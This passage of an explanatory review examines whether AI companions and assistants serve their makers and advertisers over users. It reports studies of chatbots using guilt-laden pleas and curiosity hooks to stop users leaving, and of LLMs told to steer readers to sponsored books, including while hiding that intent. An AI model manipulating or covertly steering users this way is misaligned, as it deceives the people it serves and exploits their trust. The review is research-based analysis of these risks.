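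To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. When Jessie replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective reply was a hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." It kept people for an average of 98 seconds, and they sent 3.6 messages. Both effects are large by the usual standards (d = 1.02 and 1.31).

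The paper's abstract reports an increase of "up to 14×", but the averages give a ratio of nearly 16 for messages and only about 6 for time. Both ratios look large because people in the comparison group hardly stayed at all. People who got the hook stayed less than a minute and a half longer, and those who wanted to hear the "one more thing" more or less had to reply.

The reply closest to Donath's mechanism was much less effective. Jessie told some participants that it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave. On average, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages, the smallest increases of any tactic (d = 0.38 and 0.43). De Freitas and colleagues also measured guilt, enjoyment, curiosity and anger to see which explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics, as people wrote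 back to object. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement.

The conversations give Donath more support. The researchers read 250 exchanges in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. About 43% of these people answered politely, although three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One participant, faced with repeated pleas, assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". People who soften their words for a program seem to care how it takes them, as Donath would expect. But the researchers did not include politeness among the four feelings they measured, so how much it contributed to the extra time is unknown.

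In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 70 for pleading and 74 for the imaginary grab, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hook scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, even though people rated it as more manipulative. A company that wants more of its users' time would therefore do better to arouse their curiosity than to make its chatbot seem hurt. None of these experiments tested whether people who stay to talk for an extra minute are also more likely to buy something.

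### Chatbots that promote products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading LLMs at the start of 2026. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest.

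| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

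Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The increase of almost 39 percentage points over the search page is the largest commercial effect in these studies, and it came from how the chatbot described the books. Switching from a search page to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot promoting sponsored titles praised them, tied them to the reader's tastes, and either attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. It rarely stated outright falsehoods. Criticizing the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, though the researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally.

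Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their book about as often as other participants. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them was about five percentage points lower. However, little was at stake, since nobody had to spend their own money on the book.

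The labels help test whether people become wary when they learn who is behind a machine's conversation. Participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw which ones, but most still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point drop in sponsored choices was not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a true drop of ten points. Participants had no friendship with the chatbot that could make them feel betrayed, so the experiment doesn't settle how people would react to the same disclosure from a companion they trusted.

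Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, because it had to treat the other books more fairly. It still steered 41% of people to a sponsored book, and only 15% noticed any bias. Donath expected controllers to favour quiet influence over open selling, and this result shows that quiet influence can work even in a single conversation.

Users may have a simple defence against this kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve LLMs. A user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) asking for a table removed the effect in every model, though harmful sponsored products remained a concern. The experiments tested what the models recommended, not what people bought. A table would plausibly help human shoppers too, because a chatbot filling one in would find it harder to describe one product warmly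 and the others in a few flat words. But people have to think of asking, and fewer than a quarter of the people Salvi's chatbots openly steered noticed any bias.

Donath also worried about political persuasion. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which LLMs influenced voters, wrote persuasive political advertisements and debated capably, often matching or surpassing human persuaders. They note that this work mostly relied on questionnaires about opinions, and that in one earlier study LLMs persuaded mainly through analytical, evidence-based argument. This is again persuasion by supplying information, and it does not test Donath's scenario, in which a voter wavers because three friendly machines look disappointed.

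### Whether influence grows with time

Donath's forecast depends on what happens once a companion has had time to become important to someone. De Freitas and colleagues tested a small part of this by giving 1,160 people either 5 or 15 minutes with the chatbot before the farewell. The curiosity hook worked equally well in both groups, which shows that it doesn't require a friendship, since ten extra minutes are hardly enough to form one.

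Xu and colleagues brought 66 of their participants back a week later for a second game with the robot. Their average attachment fell slightly, from 4.33 to 4.04 on the seven-point scale, and they stood for about a minute less than in the first session. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. The personal appeal again kept people standing about 50 seconds longer than the health reasons did, but the difference was not statistically significant in this smaller group. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have felt less need to be polite to a robot they already knew. Either would be a problem for a sponsor who expects influence to grow on its own. But the second visit nearly repeated the first, and a companion that remembers its owner and has new things to talk about might hold people's interest better.

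The longest comparison used the kind of robot Donath began with. In *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) had 19 female students spend twelve sessions over a month with a Labrador and another twelve with Sony's 2018 AIBO. Half started with the dog and half with the robot. The students reported much stronger attachment to the dogs (d = 1.02), but the difference was not significant in a statistical model that also accounted for order and personality. In 79% of questionnaire responses, they said a robot could not be as good a companion as a dog.

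Klumpe and colleagues also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, before and after some of the sessions. Over the month, the students' oxytocin response to the dogs grew while their response to the AIBOs declined. Even at the end, the difference was not quite statistically significant, and that comparison included only eight students. The experiment tested attachment and involved no persuasion. It suggests that people become less attached to a robot dog than to a real one, at least among students whom researchers assigned to the robot. Owners who held funerals for their AIBOs had chosen to buy them and had lived with them for years, and they may have been unusually ready to love them.

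None of these studies measured what people bought during a long relationship with a companion. Salvi and colleagues list their single session as a limitation and say that repeated contact could either strengthen the effect or make people sceptical. A direct test would give people the same sponsored suggestion from a companion they had used for months and from an unfamiliar program, then compare what they bought with their own money.

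## Whose interests companion products have served since 2018

Nobody has run that experiment, but Amazon invested heavily in a similar idea. It generally sold its Alexa speakers at or below cost, put them in millions of homes, and expected owners to shop by voice.

### The forecast for Alexa

In 2018 Donath quoted a forecast that Alexa could bring Amazon more than $11 billion in revenue by 2020, with $4 billion from device sales and $7 billion from purchases made through Alexa. But Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents described in Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report.

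These figures measure different things. A business can take in $11 billion and still lose money, and the loss also covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells. Former members of the Alexa shopping team gave stronger evidence against the forecast, saying orders through Alexa brought in no meaningful revenue. Customers mostly checked the weather and set alarms. One former senior employee recalled a fear that Amazon had hired 10,000 people only to make "a smart timer". Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used the speaker to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought.

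Amazon persisted partly because of an internal measure called downstream impact, which credits a device with what its owners later spend elsewhere at Amazon. The measure made sense for the Kindle, whose owners tend to buy e-books. It worked badly for the Echo, and it let teams count the same money twice. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership programme, the Echo and Fire TV teams could both claim part of the fee. Donath was right about what Amazon wanted from Alexa, but the forecast she quoted greatly overestimated how much people would buy by voice.

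Advertising did not make up the difference. Ads on the speakers bothered users, so Amazon limited them. But this early record is a poor test of Donath's theory, because Alexa then mainly carried out commands and answered short questions, which gave it little chance to show tastes of its own or to describe one product more warmly than another.

Amazon's more ambitious devices did no better. Amazon withdrew the Echo Look, a camera that gave clothing advice, in 2020. Astro, a $1,600 home robot that cost more than $1 billion to develop, was still sold only by invitation in 2024.

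### What Amazon keeps

Donath also predicted that companions would report on their owners. Amazon saves a recording of each spoken request and creates a transcript, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

That penalty settled a case that the department brought in 2023 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default and left transcripts of them in some databases even when parents asked for deletion. The complaint also said that Amazon used data it had unlawfully kept to improve Alexa. The FTC noted that children's recordings are valuable for this because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'. Because Amazon settled, the allegations never went to trial.

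The case supports part of Donath's prediction. By the government's account, Amazon used children's speech collected by a device in the home for its own benefit, against some parents' wishes. But the charges concerned storage, deletion and training, and the government did not accuse Amazon of passing the recordings to advertisers.

In March 2025 Amazon stopped offering a setting that processed voice commands on the device and kept the audio off its servers, saying it was expanding Alexa's generative AI features, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. The news agency UNB reported that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. It was available only on three Echo models, and only to US users with the device set to English, so the low use does not show that other customers were indifferent. Customers can still stop Amazon from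 saving their recordings, but the audio is sent to its servers either way.

The 2025 change affects where Amazon processes a command, not when the device starts recording. It therefore doesn't amount to the constant listening that Donath had expected people to allow from assistants they trusted.

### Alexa learns to sell

Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, uses generative AI and can hold longer conversations. It costs $20 a month or comes with Prime, according to Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025). By August 2026, Amazon also offered it free on every Fire TV device in the United States, with or without Prime, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*.

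Advertisers pay as well. Earlier versions of Alexa played recorded ads between songs and occasionally showed banner ads on a screen. In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, proposed putting ads into conversations with Alexa+ and suggested that customers might later be able to pay for an ad-free version, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy to Bring AI-Driven Ads into Alexa+ Conversational Shopping*. That August, Amazon began mixing sponsored products with ordinary recommendations when people used an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, to ask Alexa+ about shopping, as it announced in Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025).

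By June 2026 Amazon was selling "Conversational Ads", which it says put brand messages into "personalized, natural dialogue". Amazon automatically enrols advertisers who already run sponsored ads, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). In Amazon's example, a customer asks to see mirrorless cameras and a sponsored one appears among the results. This is similar to an ordinary search ad, except that the customer can then ask Alexa about the camera and tell it to add one to the cart.

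An advertising format that Amazon launched later that month comes closer to Donath's prediction. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an advertisement for Papa Johns. Alexa remembers their favourite toppings from past conversations, asks if they would like a large pepperoni "for a relaxing night in", and can then place the order.

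Here the assistant makes the offer itself, using what it has learned about the customer. The customer has seen the advertisement, so the sponsor is not hidden, and someone who wants pizza may find the offer useful. Donath worried about a companion that favours a brand without showing that anyone has paid. The pizza scenario lacks that secrecy, but it uses the memory and conversational manner that would make secret favouritism effective.

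Amazon has released figures on sponsored prompts, a related format on its shopping site that opens a conversation about a product. It reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt keep talking about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions (the sales an advertiser counts as successes) by 6%. Amazon published these figures to attract advertisers and did not explain how it measured them. They also describe people who were already shopping, so they are weak evidence of whether affection for an assistant makes people buy more.

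Amazon may extend advertising further. New Alexa+ features have tended to launch without ads and gain them later, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In November 2026 Amazon began letting invited customers shop by text message with a contact called "Alexa Shopping". Rijo (2026) wrote in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that Amazon has not said whether these conversations will carry ads. A text message has room for only a few products, so a sponsored product would face less competition there than on a results page.

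### Robots that need their makers

Sony brought back its robot dog, AIBO, in January 2018, and later that year sold it in the United States for about $2,900, including three years of cloud service. The new AIBO has cameras and recognises faces, and much of its apparent development depends on Sony's servers. Sony does not sell it in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data such as face scans.

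Owners still pay for the robot, and Sony has not turned it into an advertising medium. But Donath's description of the first AIBO, which its buyer owned completely, does not fit the current model. Sony now benefits from an owner's attachment after the sale, because an owner who is fond of the robot has reason to keep paying for the service.

Cynthia Breazeal, whom Donath quoted hoping for a technological Jiminy Cricket, founded Jibo, a company that sold a talking tabletop robot for about $900. It ran out of money within about a year of the first deliveries. In 2019 the robots told their owners that the servers would soon shut down and thanked them for their companionship. The owners had paid in full and no sponsor was involved, but they were still at risk because the robot's personality depended on servers the company could not afford to run.

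*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this exposure to a product's closure among the traits that could hurt users. The paper describes possible causes of harm but does not test them. Owners of the first AIBO could use private repairers, but a repairer cannot replace a company's servers.

Robots have probably stayed free of advertising partly because so few people own them. Advertising made *La Presse*, the newspaper in Donath's example, more profitable while its readership grew. *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIBO sells at most tens of thousands of units in Japan. It also cites research on a "three-month barrier", after which owners of such robots tend to lose interest.

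Price may not be the only obstacle. Macdonald and colleagues showed 163 people pictures and videos of five robots, including a robot seal and a vacuum cleaner, and asked about them as household pets. About 46% objected on principle because the robots were artificial. The others had reservations that better design might address, such as a robot's limited responses. Participants never met the robots, so their answers may not predict how they would feel after living with one.

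Toys may reach more families. Knox and colleagues mention Curio's stuffed animals, which use a language model to talk to children as young as three. Such a toy is much closer than Alexa to the dog in the OppenheimerFunds advertisement, and a child is less able than an adult to ask who receives the conversation.

### Companions that people pay for

Companion chatbots have grown much faster than robots, since they need no motors and run on phones people already own. Replika and Character.AI each have millions of active users. Both offer free access and sell subscriptions, and Character.AI has also shown advertisements to people who do not pay.

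A company can put its own interests ahead of its users' even if it carries no advertising. A subscription gives it less reason to sell the user to a sponsor, but it also gives it a reason to make leaving difficult, as suggested by De Freitas and colleagues' audit, in which companions pleaded with users who said goodbye. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companion, and reports of companions saying that the prospect hurt them. They also note that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

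A companion's maker can also change how it treats customers, even when they are paying for it. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed the erotic role-play that some customers had come to treat as part of a relationship. Many were distraught, and Luka later restored it for existing users. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) gives such sudden changes of "personality" as an example of how attachment can cause real distress.

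Paying does not guarantee privacy either, because the company's servers handle the conversations. Luka has said it does not use the content of these conversations for advertising. But in 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined it €5 million, finding that it had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and failed to check their ages.

People can reveal a lot in these conversations. Garofalo and Vecchione's *All the Lonely People* (2025) draws on interviews, diaries and focus groups with people who use chatbots for company or emotional support. Participants often turned to the chatbots late at night, and were relieved not to have to worry about being judged. In the experiment Donath cited, by contrast, people presented themselves flatteringly to a computer with a human face. People may be franker with a text chatbot because they do not feel watched. If so, a sponsor could learn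 more from the chatbot, but the chatbot would have less of the power that Donath thought came from the wish to make a good impression.

### Assistants that carry advertising

ChatGPT is a general assistant that many people also use for emotional support. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health. OpenAI does use the topic of a conversation to choose an advertisement, and it may also use past chats unless the user turns personalisation off.

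Amazon has since expanded this business. In September 2026 it began a pilot that lets selected US advertisers, including Delta Vacations, extend their campaigns into ChatGPT. According to Adams (2026), in *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*, OpenAI decides where the advertisements appear. Amazon, which controls its own assistant, therefore also sells access to ChatGPT's users.

Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the policy in October 2025, to take effect on 16 December. Someone who chatted about hiking, for instance, might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or political views for this purpose. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

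Meta's policy confirms Donath's prediction about surveillance more clearly than anything Amazon has announced. People talk to an assistant that seems to listen, and Meta uses what they say to sell advertising. But the policy does not go as far as her prediction about persuasion, because the assistant does not have to recommend the advertised products. ChatGPT's labelled advertisements do not go that far either, provided OpenAI keeps its promise to keep advertising from influencing the answers.

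That promise matters because a slanted answer is harder to notice than a label beside it. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot moved people towards sponsored titles mainly by how it described them. A company could do the same without changing anything visible on the page. No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Meta or a companion company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a sponsor, but outsiders would struggle to detect this because they would need to compare many conversations and know which companies had paid.

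### How many people use AI for company

AI companions give advertisers an audience that social robots never did. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month.

That figure doesn't show how companions affect the teenagers who use them. Even if a survey found that frequent users were lonelier than others, the cause would be unclear. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

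The estimate also doesn't measure how many teenagers a companion has persuaded to buy something. Asking teenagers would not give a reliable count, since most participants in Salvi's experiment did not notice that a chatbot was steering them.

### What the laws cover

The first laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with safety and with whether users know they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, also requires disclosure and a response to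 signs of suicidal thinking.

Luria, like Berzuk and colleagues, doubts that such disclosure achieves much. Participants in Garofalo and Vecchione's research often said first that the chatbot was not real, then described how much it comforted them. Luria proposes that designers instead remove false signs of a mind, such as a well-timed "hmm" or a claim to enjoy the conversation. This would weaken the trust cues that Donath worries about, but an assistant without those signs could still recommend whatever its sponsor wanted.

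A Utah law deals directly with whose commercial interests chatbots serve, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, suppliers of these chatbots have had to identify any advertisement in a conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it. Suppliers may not use what a person tells the chatbot to decide which products to advertise, and the law restricts the sale and sharing of those conversations. This gives patients in Utah some protection against the therapeutic robot in Donath's 2018 example, which asks about feelings to find weak points for a marketing firm.

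The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, but it applies only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A companion that nudged its user towards one brand of trainers would probably fall below that threshold. California's companion law, SB 243, does not prohibit a chatbot from promoting a sponsor's shoes to a teenager between the reminders it must give every three hours, though general advertising law may require the company to disclose that the recommendation is paid for.
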